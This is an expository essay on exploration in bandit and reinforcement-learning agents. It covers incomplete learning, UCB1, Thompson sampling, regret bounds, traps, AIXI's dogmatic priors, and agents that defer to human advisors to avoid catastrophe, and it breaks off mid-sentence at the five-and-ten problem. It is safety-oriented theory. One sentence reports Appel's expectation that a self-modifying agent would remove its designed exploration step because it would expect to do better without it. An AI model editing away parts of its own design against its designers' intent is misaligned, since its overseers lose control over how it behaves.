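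Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, introduced the problem to economics with a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) summarize his result in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*. A seller who chooses from a finite set of prices to maximize discounted profit may never learn the true demand, and so can settle on a worse price for good. Economists call this incomplete learning. Two shops facing the same demand might therefore charge different prices forever, even though both priced optimally, because their first few customers happened to respond differently.

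The problem may persist even when a seller isn't limited to a few prices and can experiment cheaply by changing its price slightly. Harrison and colleagues give an example in which a seller knows that one of two demand curves is correct. On the steep curve, the share of customers who buy is 1.4 − 0.9 × price, and on the flat curve it is 0.8 − 0.3 × price. The best price is about 0.78 if demand is steep and 1.33 if it is flat. At a price of exactly 1, half of the customers buy on either curve, so the seller can't learn from sales at that price which curve is correct.

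If the seller gives the flat curve a probability of 2/3, it expects a fraction 1 − 0.5 × price of customers to buy, so a price of 1 maximizes immediate revenue. A greedy seller then charges 1 forever. Its sales record grows, but its beliefs never change, and it earns 6% or 8% less than it could, depending on which curve is correct. Harrison and colleagues show that a greedy seller that starts elsewhere can also converge on such a price.

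*Some People Never Learn, Rationally* (Loertscher and McLennan, 2020) explains how an agent's beliefs can be drawn towards a point where its actions are uninformative. As the beliefs approach that point, the actions become less informative, so each result moves the beliefs less. Suppose that each result either halves the distance to the point or increases it by half, with equal probability. The average distance doesn't change, but one step of each kind leaves the beliefs at 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of their original distance. Over many steps, the beliefs are therefore likely to get closer and closer to the point.

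They prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, if a greedy agent can fall into such a trap, so can an optimal agent that cares about the future but discounts it heavily enough. A very patient agent generally avoids nearly uninformative actions, so as its beliefs change, its price jumps from one side of the uninformative price to the other.

Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, proved that, under broad conditions, an agent's beliefs eventually converge. Whether they converge to the truth depends on the problem, and in some cases complete learning is optimal.

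### Is it irrational never to find out?

One answer is that nothing has gone wrong. The agent wanted the highest discounted payoff and chose the policy with the highest expected one. Knowledge was useful to it only as a way of getting payoffs, so it stopped experimenting when the expected loss from doing so exceeded the expected benefit. Take the agents with δ = 0.5 that start at 0.35 and stop after one failure. If their initial probability was accurate, 87% of them are right to stop, and making them all continue would lose the group more discounted payoff than it gained. On this view, the other 13% were unlucky, but it was not irrational for them to stop.

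The other answer is that an agent should prevent itself from being wrong forever if it can foresee that risk and avoid it. The loss would be very small. Easley and Kiefer (1989), in *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data*, proved that for any loss the agent is willing to accept, however small, some policy stays within that loss and still lets the agent learn everything its observations could reveal. Discounting makes this possible. An agent with δ = 0.5 could follow the optimal policy for twenty rounds and only then start testing the risky action from time to time. The rounds after the twentieth make up about a millionth of the total weight, so the tests reduce the agent's discounted payoff by almost nothing. If the action is good, the agent then gains 0.6 in most rounds for as long as it runs. But Easley and Kiefer also found that other nearly optimal policies end up with very different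 beliefs, so near-optimality alone doesn't guarantee that an agent learns.

The two answers differ over the discount factor more than over the agent's reasoning. A shop that may close next year has good reason to give later rounds little weight, and may reasonably never learn its best price. But if an agent will run for a million rounds and discounts them only because its designer needed finite sums, the first answer is much weaker, because the agent's optimal policy then maximizes a quantity that nobody cares about. Both answers also take the agent's initial probabilities for granted. The optimal policy is optimal only by the agent's own estimate of its chances, so an agent that starts with a badly mistaken *p* of 0.01 will decline even at δ = 0.99.

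## How much exploration guarantees learning, and at what cost?

An agent that discounts later rounds may be right to stop experimenting, but one that runs for a very long time and counts every round equally needs a rule that never stops experimenting completely. Bandit theorists have studied four such rules in particular: constant epsilon-exploration, epsilon-exploration that becomes rarer over time, upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling.

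### Exploring at random

With a constant epsilon, exploration comes entirely from a random draw in each round, which ignores everything the agent has learned.

Suppose the risky action is good and the agent already knows it. With epsilon at 0.1, half of the agent's random choices are the safe action, so it loses an average of 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 a round. That adds up to 30 over 1,000 rounds and 30,000 over a million. The regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds because the agent keeps exploring long after it has nothing useful left to learn.

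An agent that never stops exploring may also have to account for its own random actions when it plans. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) gives an example with two routes, one of which leads through a state where a wrong action brings a large penalty. An agent that never takes the wrong action should choose that route, which is worth 75.8 to it, over the other, which is worth 74.9. If half of its actions are random, the route through that state is worth 58.6 and the other 58.8, so it should choose the other.

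The obvious fix is to let epsilon shrink. Singh and colleagues state two conditions for this: the agent must try every action infinitely often, and in the limit it must exploit with probability 1. The second condition requires epsilon to tend to zero. The first limits how fast it can do so. With two actions and an exploration probability of εₜ in round *t*, the agent picks the risky action at random with probability εₜ/2, so

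$$P(\text{no random trial after round } m) = \prod_{t>m}\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon_t}{2}\right) \le \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{t>m}\varepsilon_t\right)$$

If the exploration probabilities sum to infinity, the right-hand side is zero for every *m*. The agent is then certain to try the risky action again at every stage, and with unlimited trials the average payoff it observes approaches the true average. If the sum is finite, the agent makes only finitely many random trials, and a few unlucky ones can mislead it permanently.

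The schedule 1/*t* has an infinite sum, because rounds 3 and 4 together add more than 1/2, rounds 5 to 8 add more than 1/2, and so does every later doubling. The schedule 2 to the power −*t* adds up to only 1, so the agent makes on average half a random trial of the risky action in its entire run, and in 58% of runs it makes none. A gentler decline such as 1/*t*² doesn't solve the problem either, since its sum is about 1.64 and the chance of never making a random trial of the risky action is still 36%.

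The table shows how much payoff the agent loses by exploring if the risky action is good, and how likely the agent is to make no random trial of that action.

| Exploration probability in round *t* | Cost of exploring over 1,000 rounds | Same, over 1,000,000 rounds | Chance of no random trial in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 30,000 | practically 0 |
| *t* to the power −1/3 | 45 | 4,500 | practically 0 |
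| 1/*t* | 2.2 | 4.3 | 1.8% |
| 2 to the power −*t* | 0.3 | 0.3 | 58% |

The low figures for exploring with probability 1/*t* count only the payoff lost to exploration. They leave out the payoff lost to mistaken exploitation, when the agent takes the wrong action because it believes that action is best.

Mistaken exploitation can lose much more payoff. The agent that starts at *p* = 0.35 prefers the safe action until a trial changes that preference. With a constant epsilon of 0.1, it waits 19 rounds on average for its first random trial and loses about 11 in payoff. With an epsilon of 1/*t*, the wait takes up about 35 of the first 1,000 rounds on average and loses about 21. Over a million rounds, it takes up about 1,130 and loses about 680. The first trial may also fail, and the agent then has to wait again while random trials are even rarer.

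The 1/*t* schedule therefore guarantees that the agent eventually learns, but not that its total regret stays low. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) proved in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* that total regret grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds if the probability of exploring is a large enough multiple of 1/*t*. With *K* actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, their agent explores with probability *cK*/(*d*²*t*), capped at 1. The value of *d* must be no larger than the gap between the average payoffs of the best and second-best actions, and *c* must be large enough (above 5, for example).

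The agent must therefore know something in advance about the gap, which is part of what it is trying to learn. In the running example, rescaled so that the payoffs are 0 for a failure, 1 for a success and 0.5 for the safe action, the gap is 0.3 if the risky action is good and 0.2 if it is bad. The agent has to use 0.2 to cover both cases, and with that value the formula gives about 250 rounds of purely random choices before exploration begins to decline.

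Much less exploration is usually enough in practice, but the right amount is hard to guess. Auer and colleagues ran simulations of 100,000 rounds on seven bandit problems with two or ten actions. A shrinking epsilon did best on almost all of them if they tuned *c* separately for each problem and told the agent the true gap. No single value of *c* worked reasonably well on all seven, and performance usually fell quickly as *c* moved away from its best value. Even the tuned rule did poorly on some problems with many inferior actions, because it explored the worst actions as often as the promising ones.

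An agent that knows nothing about the gap can explore more. Slivkins shows that if epsilon falls roughly as *t* to the power −1/3, regret grows no faster than about *t* to the power 2/3, whatever the gap. But as *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) points out, regret under such a fixed schedule doesn't improve on easier problems, because the rule doesn't steer exploration towards the better actions.

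### Adding a bonus for uncertainty

An agent can also decide what to explore by looking at its own record. The UCB1 algorithm, which Auer and colleagues introduced in the same paper, tries every action once and from then on takes whichever action has the highest score:

$$\text{score}_t(a) = \bar{\mu}_t(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_t(a)}}$$

The first term is the average payoff of action *a* so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *n*ₜ(*a*) is the number of times the agent has taken it. The second term is a bonus that makes the agent explore. An action's bonus shrinks when the agent takes it and otherwise grows slowly but without limit, so the agent eventually returns to every action even though the rule involves no randomness.

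Suppose the agent tries each action once in the running example, and the risky action fails:

1. In round 3, both bonuses are 1.48. The safe action scores 0.5 + 1.48 = 1.98 and the risky one 0 + 1.48, so the agent takes the safe action.
2. In round 4, the safe action's bonus is down to 1.18 and its score to 1.68. The risky action's bonus has risen to 1.67, and the safe action narrowly wins again.
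3. In round 5, the safe action scores 1.54 and the risky one 1.79. The agent tries the risky action again.

The size of the bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent payoffs is likely to be from the true value. For a given number of trials, the probability that an action's true average lies above its score in round *t* is at most *t* to the power −4, or one in 10,000 in round 10. So the score is nearly always an overestimate, which the agent corrects by choosing the action and observing its payoffs. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) calls the general principle "optimism in face of uncertainty". The agent assumes the most favourable environment that fits the data and does what would be best there.

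A related algorithm in Slivkins's textbook requires confidence before it drops an action, whereas the earlier agent required 90% confidence before it took a risk. The algorithm alternates between two actions until it is confident that one is better, so it keeps gathering evidence about both while it is unsure.

Auer and colleagues proved that after *T* rounds, UCB1's average regret is at most

$$8\sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0}\frac{\ln T}{\Delta_a} + \left(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\right)\sum_a \Delta_a$$

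where Δₐ is the gap between the best action's average payoff and that of action *a*. The argument is short. UCB1 takes an inferior action only if the best action's average is far too low, the inferior action's average is far too high, or it has tried the inferior action too few times for the bonus to have shrunk below half the gap. The first two are so improbable that they add only a constant to the expected number of mistakes, even over an infinite run. The third can't happen once the agent has tried the action 8 ln *T*/Δₐ² times.

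The agent does not need to know the gap in advance, but the guarantee is weak in short runs. With a gap of 0.3, it limits regret on the rescaled payoffs to about 186 over 1,000 rounds, while an agent that chose wrongly every time would lose 300. Over a million rounds, the limit is about 370, while the agent that was always wrong would lose 300,000.

### Acting on a random guess

Thompson sampling is the oldest of the four rules. William Thompson proposed it in 1933, in the first paper on the bandit problem. In the running example, each round goes as follows:

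1. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, "good" with probability *p* and "bad" with probability 1 − *p*.
2. It takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true.
3. It updates *p* on the result.

At *p* = 0.35 the agent therefore takes the risky action in 35% of rounds. If the first trial fails, *p* drops to 0.13, and the agent waits 7.5 rounds on average before the next trial. As the agent becomes surer that the action is bad, it tries the action less often but never rules it out. With more than two possibilities, the agent keeps a probability distribution over each action's average payoff, draws one value from each distribution, and takes the action with the highest value.

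Thompson sampling explores because the agent is uncertain, and it explores less as that uncertainty shrinks. It still uses initial probabilities, but bad ones do less harm than they do under the optimal discounted policy. Even an agent that starts at *p* = 0.01 tries the risky action about once in a hundred rounds, and a few successes then correct the error. Only an initial probability of exactly zero would prevent this.

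Epsilon-exploration has an identifiable exploration step, so an observer who could see inside the agent would know which choices were experiments. *Musings on Exploration* argues that Thompson sampling is the only common strategy without a step that a hostile environment could single out. A commenter objects that the agent still randomizes over its beliefs, and the author concedes that an environment could instead single out any choice the agent doesn't rank first.

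### The least that any rule can lose

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, proved that logarithmic growth is the best an agent can hope for. Their theorem covers every rule that does reasonably well on all the problems the agent might face, in the sense that its average regret grows more slowly than any positive power of *T*, such as *T* to the power 0.01. This condition excludes a rule like "always take the first action", which has no regret when that action happens to be the best and an enormous regret otherwise. For actions that either succeed or fail, every rule that meets the condition satisfies

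$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{R(T)}{\ln T} \ge \sum_{a:\,\mu(a)<\mu^*}\frac{\mu^*-\mu(a)}{\text{kl}(q_a,q^*)}$$

where *R*(*T*) is now the average regret, *q*ₐ is the success rate of action *a* and *q*\* that of the best action. The denominator is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$\text{kl}(q,r) = q\ln\frac{q}{r} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-r}$$

which measures how much evidence one trial gives, on average, that the success rate is *q* and not *r*.

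Suppose an agent has two risky actions that each pay +1 on success and −1 on failure. They succeed 80% and 30% of the time, but the agent knows neither rate. The divergence is 0.58, so in the long run the agent has to take the worse action about ln *T*/0.58 times. That is about 24 times in a million rounds, and each time the agent loses 1 on average compared with taking the better action. If the worse action succeeds 70% of the time instead, each trial gives only a twentieth as much evidence, so the agent needs about 490 trials. Each trial then loses only 0.2 on average, but the total loss is 98.

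The agent needs this many trials of an apparently bad action because the best action could, with small probability, produce the same results. Suppose that in a second world, the action that succeeds 30% of the time instead succeeds slightly more than 80% of the time and is the best one. After *m* trials of this action, the results the agent has typically seen are about e to the power −0.58*m* times as likely in the second world as in the first. If the agent made only half the required number of trials, this factor would be about 1/√*T*. In the second world, the agent would then have a chance of roughly 1/√*T* of seeing the same misleading results and neglecting the best action for nearly all of the *T* rounds. Its average loss there would grow like √*T*, which the theorem's condition rules out.

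Because the number of tests grows logarithmically, the agent never stops testing, but the share of rounds it spends on tests shrinks toward zero. Each time the number of rounds doubles, the agent in the 80% and 30% case needs only about 1.2 more trials of the worse action.

The theorem assumes that the agent can't rule out an action slightly better than the current best, so it doesn't apply to the running example, where the agent knows that the risky action has only two possible success rates. It also describes only the long run. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *The True Shape of Regret in Bandit problems*, simulated Thompson sampling on six actions with success rates from 0.5% to 5%, and compared its regret with the Lai-Robbins formula. After 2,000 rounds, the formula gives a regret of about 124 for those rates. An agent that took the worst action every time would have a regret of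 only 90, so the formula isn't yet a lower limit on regret at that stage.

### Which rules come close

Lai and Robbins also constructed a rule that attains their bound exactly in the long run. The agent treats the action with the highest average payoff, among those it has tried often enough, as the leader. It takes another action only if that action's upper confidence bound is at least as high as the leader's average. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that a later algorithm, KL-UCB, can come arbitrarily close to the bound when each action either succeeds or fails.

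UCB1's trials of the worse action also grow logarithmically, but its guarantee is weaker. In the 80% and 30% case, Auer and colleagues proved that it tries the worse action at most about 32 ln *T* times on average, nearly nineteen times the minimum. This is an upper bound, so UCB1 may do better. A variant with smaller bonuses did much better in their simulations, but they couldn't prove a guarantee for it.

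Thompson sampling also has logarithmic regret, but nobody proved this until 2012. Epsilon-greedy doesn't achieve it with a constant epsilon, only with one that shrinks on a schedule suited to the gap between the best and second-best average payoffs.

If two actions are almost equally good, the logarithmic guarantees become useless because they divide by the gap. But an agent can't lose much by confusing such actions. If the gap is 0.0001, it loses at most 100 over a million rounds. The hardest gaps are those just too small to detect in *T* rounds, roughly 1/√*T*. Every rule has a regret of about √(*KT*) or more on some problem with *K* actions. UCB1 and Thompson sampling stay within a logarithmic factor of this, while an exploration schedule of *t* to the power −1/3 only guarantees a regret close to *T* to the power 2/3. Over a million rounds, these bounds are 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants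 and logarithms.

All these results concern average regret, and regret in an individual run can be much higher. According to Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, UCB-type rules have some chance of regret proportional to the number of rounds *T*, and this chance falls only as a power of *T*.

### What the guarantees assume

Theorists have relaxed the more technical assumptions. Setting UCB1's bonus requires knowing the range of possible payoffs. Auer and colleagues' proofs don't require payoffs to be fully independent, only that an action's average payoff stays the same whatever has happened before. If payoffs drift, an agent with a shrinking epsilon takes longer and longer to detect the change. Singh and colleagues describe this as a choice between settling on the optimal actions and staying able to adapt, and the need to adapt is the best argument for a constant epsilon.

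Three other assumptions matter more for an agent outside the casino:

- An action's payoff depends on the action and not on why the agent took it. The agent uses results from its experiments to predict what the same action would pay as a considered choice, so both must have the same average payoff. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe an algorithm, Exp3, that copes with payoffs set by an opponent. If the opponent reacts to the agent's past choices, however, regret becomes ambiguous, as it does in a repeated Newcomb's problem.
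- Trials recur. The agent has to face the same choice many times, with time left to use what it learns. When its actions also change its situation, it must be able to get back to where it was, and Singh and colleagues accordingly assume that every state can be reached from every other.
- No trial does lasting damage. A bad result may cost the agent that round's payoff, but the next round must offer the same actions on the same terms. Trying every action infinitely often is harmless only under this assumption, because it includes any action that could ruin the agent permanently.

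## What if one trial can do permanent harm?

A trap is an outcome that permanently lowers what the agent can obtain, such as a crash for a self-driving car. Suppose an agent has one safe action and one that destroys it, and takes the fatal one only when it explores by choosing between the two actions at random. With a constant epsilon of 0.1, it takes the fatal action with probability 0.05 each round, so its chance of surviving *T* rounds is 0.95 to the power *T*, which is 49% for 14 rounds and 0.6% for 100.

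If the agent explores with probability 1/*t* in round *t*, its chance of survival is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\left(1-\frac{1}{2t}\right) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi T}}$$

which is 1.8% after 1,000 rounds and 0.06% after a million. For a harmless action, the same formula gives the chance that the agent never tries it at random, so any schedule that guarantees a test also guarantees ruin if the action is fatal. With probabilities of 1/*t*², which don't guarantee a test, the agent has a 36% chance of surviving forever.

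Ruin may take a long time, though. If the action kills only one time in a hundred, an agent with a constant epsilon of 0.1 has a 0.7% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds, but an agent that explores with probability 1/*t* has a 93% chance of surviving a million. The second agent's chance of survival still tends to zero, but it takes about 10^60 rounds to fall to one half.

A cleverer rule doesn't solve the problem. UCB1 first takes every action once, so it would enter the trap within two rounds. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a simple example in which every rule fails. In the first of two environments, action *a* gives a payoff of 1 in every round, while action *b* leads to a state that gives 0 forever. In the second, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in gets no evidence until it acts, and by then it may be in the trap.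 If it first picks *a* with probability *q*, it falls into the trap with probability 1 − *q* in the first environment and *q* in the second. It therefore loses, on average, at least half of the available payoff in at least one of them.

Most guarantees in learning theory don't cover permanent harm because they assume that the agent can recover from any error or is periodically returned to its starting state. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that a robotic vehicle can't make up for a crash, no matter how well it drives afterwards.

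### AIXI and the fear of punishment

An agent could instead use its own probabilities to weigh the danger of each trial against what it might learn. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an idealized agent of this kind. It assigns a starting probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate, and halves that probability for each extra bit in the shortest such program. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward, including the value of what it might learn. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, no agent has a higher expected reward under these starting probabilities, though others may do better in a particular environment. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so theorists use it as a standard for comparison.

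The length of a program depends on the programming language, so AIXI's starting probabilities do too. This hardly matters for an agent that only predicts, because changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. But Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the choice of language can matter enormously for AIXI.

Their construction starts from any computable policy, such as "always press the left button". They define a punishing environment that behaves exactly as AIXI would ordinarily expect while the agent follows the policy, but pays 0 forever once the agent departs from it. They then combine this environment, ν, with AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments, ξ:

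$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{c}{2}\,\xi$$

where *c* is a small positive number. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and all values are discounted averages on the same scale. With *c* = 0.1, the agent reasons as follows:

1. The punishing environment has ten times the weight of the ordinary mixture, or about 91% of the total.
2. Departing from the policy would pay 0 forever with probability 0.91 and at most 1 otherwise, so it is worth at most 0.09.
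3. Following the policy is worth whatever the ordinary mixture predicts. If that is more than 0.1, the agent follows the policy.
4. Both parts of the mixture predicted the result equally well, so the 91% doesn't change, and the agent reasons the same way in the next round.

Leike and Hutter call this a "dogmatic prior". They prove that for any computable policy and any *c* above zero, some dogmatic prior makes the policy's action the only optimal one, as long as the agent has followed the policy so far and the policy's expected payoff under the ordinary mixture is above *c*. In a bandit problem, AIXI can therefore get stuck on any action with a positive average payoff. When predicting a sequence of bits, it can get stuck on a policy that is right a third of the time, although random guessing would be right half the time.

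Greater patience made the agents in earlier sections experiment for longer, but it doesn't help with a dogmatic prior, because the punishment the agent expects covers all the future rewards it values. AIXI does well in the prediction task if it values only the next reward, since later punishment can't deter it. Under the dogmatic prior, AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy correctly, so nothing it sees contradicts its false belief about the alternatives, as in a self-confirming equilibrium.

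Leike and Hutter consider such priors unnatural, but they are hard to exclude on principle. One proposal is to allow only languages whose programs can be translated to and from a standard language with few extra bits. This rule may still allow the dogmatic language. With *c* = 0.1, a program in the standard language needs at most four extra bits to run in the dogmatic one. Translating the other way requires a description of the policy, which may also be short. Someone also still has to choose the standard language. The theorem shows only that AIXI's planning method doesn't protect it from a bad prior, not that a sensible prior would trap it.

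### Agents that try everything

The obvious remedy is to make AIXI explore more, for example through Thompson sampling, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests. But Leike and Hutter had already warned that an agent can meet the usual standard of success by walking into traps. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) formalized this warning as a theorem in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

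The standard is called strong asymptotic optimality. An agent with policy π meets it if, in every computable environment ν,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\right] = 0 \quad\text{with probability 1}$$

where *h* with the subscript <*t* is everything that has happened before round *t*, V with the superscript π is the discounted average reward that the agent can expect from there, and V* is the most that any policy could expect from the same point. An agent in a trap meets the standard, because no policy could do better from inside the trap. So this is a much weaker demand than low regret, which compares the agent with what was possible from the beginning.

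The theorem applies when the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal and the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action has a value approaching the maximum of 1. Under these conditions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible.

An event remains accessible if some recognizable type of situation recurs forever, and some computable plan, started from that situation, always has at least a fixed positive probability of causing the event within a fixed number of steps. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent will therefore either be destroyed or lose any such opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent that can't reach its own destruction has usually lost most of its other abilities. They compare it to a mental hospital that keeps pens away from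 its patients.

The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose the agent carries out some plan only five times, although the opportunity keeps recurring. Imagine another environment that is identical to the true one until the sixth time and then pays the maximum reward forever.
2. This environment is computable, and the agent's experience in it is the same as in the true one. There, the agent keeps passing up a value of 1 and gets less, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. An agent that meets the standard must therefore carry out every such plan infinitely often.
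3. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it survives *n* attempts with probability at most 0.99 to the power *n*, which tends to zero.

A similar theorem holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, which need to approach the best possible value only on average over time. For these agents, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible from every type of situation that makes up a lasting share of rounds.

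Some agents do meet the stronger standard. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes one called Inq, which is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Its guarantee holds if the agent looks only a bounded distance ahead. Epsilon-exploration with probability 1/*t* isn't enough, because it can miss features of the environment that appear more and more rarely. An agent that explores this way takes the risks of exploring forever without getting the guarantee.

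Asymptotic optimality has to hold even in environments where the thousandth repetition of a seemingly pointless act brings an enormous reward, so an agent that can rule these out in advance needn't explore so much. Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing out, but he never tried it, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have had to jump to find out.

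They think it is reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk no longer seems worthwhile. In one of their examples, a familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second action never giving a reward, and its discount factor is 0.9. At the start, trying that action has a one-in-four chance of success and raises the agent's value from 0.5 to at least 0.59. But if the agent tries it in round 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another trial would then be worth at most 0.46, less than the 0.5 from the familiar action, so the agent never tries it again.

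An agent with a dogmatic prior wrongly believes that some action is a trap, so it never tries the action and never finds out that it is safe. An asymptotically optimal agent keeps exploring, so it tests every real trap for as long as it can reach it.

### What counts as a trap

In *Musings on Exploration*, Alex Appel argues against giving agents a separate exploration step. An agent that tries every action infinitely often will eventually launch a nuclear arsenal, fly downwards when it is near the ground, or overwrite its own code with random bits. Appel also expects an agent that can modify itself to remove the step, because it would expect to do better without it. A commenter replies that an agent would keep the step if it recognized that exploring was useful. Appel considers environments designed to punish exploration unfair and bases the argument on ordinary irreversible harm instead.

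Appel proposes that the agent explore only when it believes that an action isn't a trap and that the information will be worth more than what it gives up to get it. AIXI explores in the same way, so Appel has to deal with the dogmatic prior. Appel suggests that the agent defer to a human early on and later rely on indirect evidence. Small nuclear tests, for example, show that a full nuclear exchange would be dangerous. Appel also thinks that few imaginary traps will cause trouble, because an environment takes longer to describe, and is therefore less probable, if it has a law of nature that applies only when the agent takes one particular action.

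In a comment on the post, Kosoy argues that the evidence may not exist. AIXI's prior includes simple hypotheses that predict well until some critical moment and then mislead the agent, and the agent can't rule them out from what it has seen before that moment. She also argues that whether an environment contains a trap depends on how we divide our uncertainty into hypotheses.

Suppose action A leads to heaven with probability 70% and to hell with probability 30%, while action B leads to each with probability 50%. If these are chances within one known environment, the agent should take A. It may end up in hell, but no policy does better on average, so it has no expected regret.

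Now suppose each action's result is already fixed but unknown to the agent. If the results are independent, there is a 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% probability that A leads to hell and B to heaven. In that environment, an agent that takes A falls into a trap it could have avoided by taking B. With heaven worth 1 a round and hell worth 0, its regret averaged over the possible environments is now 0.15 a round. But the agent's overall probabilities, best action and expected payoff of 0.7 are the same as before.

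Kosoy concludes that designers can't realistically promise an agent that avoids every trap, but can aim for one that acts optimally according to the designers' beliefs. An agent that falls into a trap may still have reasoned well, although the harm is just as bad. But the agent is only as good as the beliefs it starts with, and Leike and Hutter showed that an agent can behave very badly while acting optimally on its own prior. Designers therefore need some way to give the agent their knowledge of what is dangerous.

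### Delegating to an advisor

People often know that something is dangerous even when they can't write a precise rule for it. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can let an advisor choose the action for a round. The advisor's action has the same effect as if the agent had taken it, and the agent sees both the action and the result.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the environment and how the advisor behaves in it. It repeatedly picks one at random according to their current probabilities, as in Thompson sampling, and for a while follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action in the current state. If so, it acts. If any of them rules this out, the action might lead to a trap, so the agent delegates to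 the advisor.

In the example with two swapped actions, the agent can't safely take *a* yet, since *a* is the trap under one hypothesis. So it delegates to the advisor. Because the advisor would avoid *a* if it were the trap, seeing the advisor take *a* lets the agent rule out that hypothesis and take *a* itself from then on.

Kosoy's theorem requires the advisor to be "sane", which means that in every state, the advisor:

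- never takes an action that lowers the long-term value the agent can reach, so it never enters a trap;
- takes a long-term optimal action with at least some small fixed probability.

A sane advisor can still be quite incompetent. In an ordinary bandit problem, where no action does lasting damage, even an advisor that acts at random is sane. Always delegating to such an advisor would do badly, so the agent has to learn to outperform it. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* dropped an earlier version's requirement that the advisor's most likely action be optimal. In the original setting, which *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes, the advisor also had to know the reward function, because the agent did not.

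With a sane advisor, the agent's average loss per round, compared with following the best policy from the start, is at most a constant times (1 − δ)^(1/4), where δ is the discount factor. The number of delegations grows roughly as (1 − δ)^(−1/4). If the agent looks 10,000 times further ahead, the upper bound on its average loss falls to a tenth, and it needs about ten times as many delegations. The agent still takes small risks, because it discards very improbable hypotheses and one of them might be true.

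The theorem covers only environments with finitely many states, and it assumes that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. The bound on regret grows roughly as the number of hypotheses to the power 3/2. The requirement that the advisor never lose long-term value can also be demanding. If a disaster might happen in any round until someone prevents it, every delay risks a permanent loss, so a sane advisor has to start on the best prevention immediately.

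Cohen and colleagues built an agent called Mentee that works in any computable environment, but with a weaker guarantee. It lets a mentor explore for it and defers more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. Its probability of deferring tends to zero, and in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid with rewards and permanent traps, using a mentor that avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred in about 7% of steps. The mentor makes Mentee's exploration safe, but Mentee can still enter a trap by mistake when it exploits.

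Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, reduce that danger by making the agent averse to anything new. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a large negative reward. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore expects little gain from an unfamiliar plan and a possible large loss. If its expected value falls too low, it hands control to a mentor. It also hands over control at random, with a probability that starts at 1 and falls as *t* to the power −1/3. Like the dogmatic prior, this prior discourages the agent from departing from what it knows, but here the mentors explore instead. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor or better in almost every round. They also prove that only a mentor can be the first to trigger an event that is simple enough to describe.

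An agent can't always reduce its need for help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved that without further assumptions, any algorithm either consults its mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. One needed assumption is that the mentor's behaviour is regular enough for the agent to learn. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues also assume that what is right in one state is usually right in similar states, which lets the agent ask for help only when a situation is unlike any it has seen. Its average loss compared with the mentor and its rate of asking then both tend to zero, even if it never meets the same state twice.

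All of these agents depend on what their advisors are willing to try. If every advisor avoids the best action because they wrongly fear it, Kosoy's second condition fails, and the other guarantees ensure only that the agent will match those mistaken advisors.

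## What goes wrong when an agent can predict its own choice?

An agent can avoid the best action even when it knows what every action pays. Suppose it can take a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. It has read the program that hands out the money, so it has nothing to learn about the payoffs, and it should take the $10. But the agent is also a program, and if it can read its own code, it may work out what it will do before acting. It then has to ask what would happen if it did something it knows it won't do.

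Decision theorists call this the five-and-ten problem. A probabilistic agent would normally estimate the payoff of taking the 10 by conditioning on that action:

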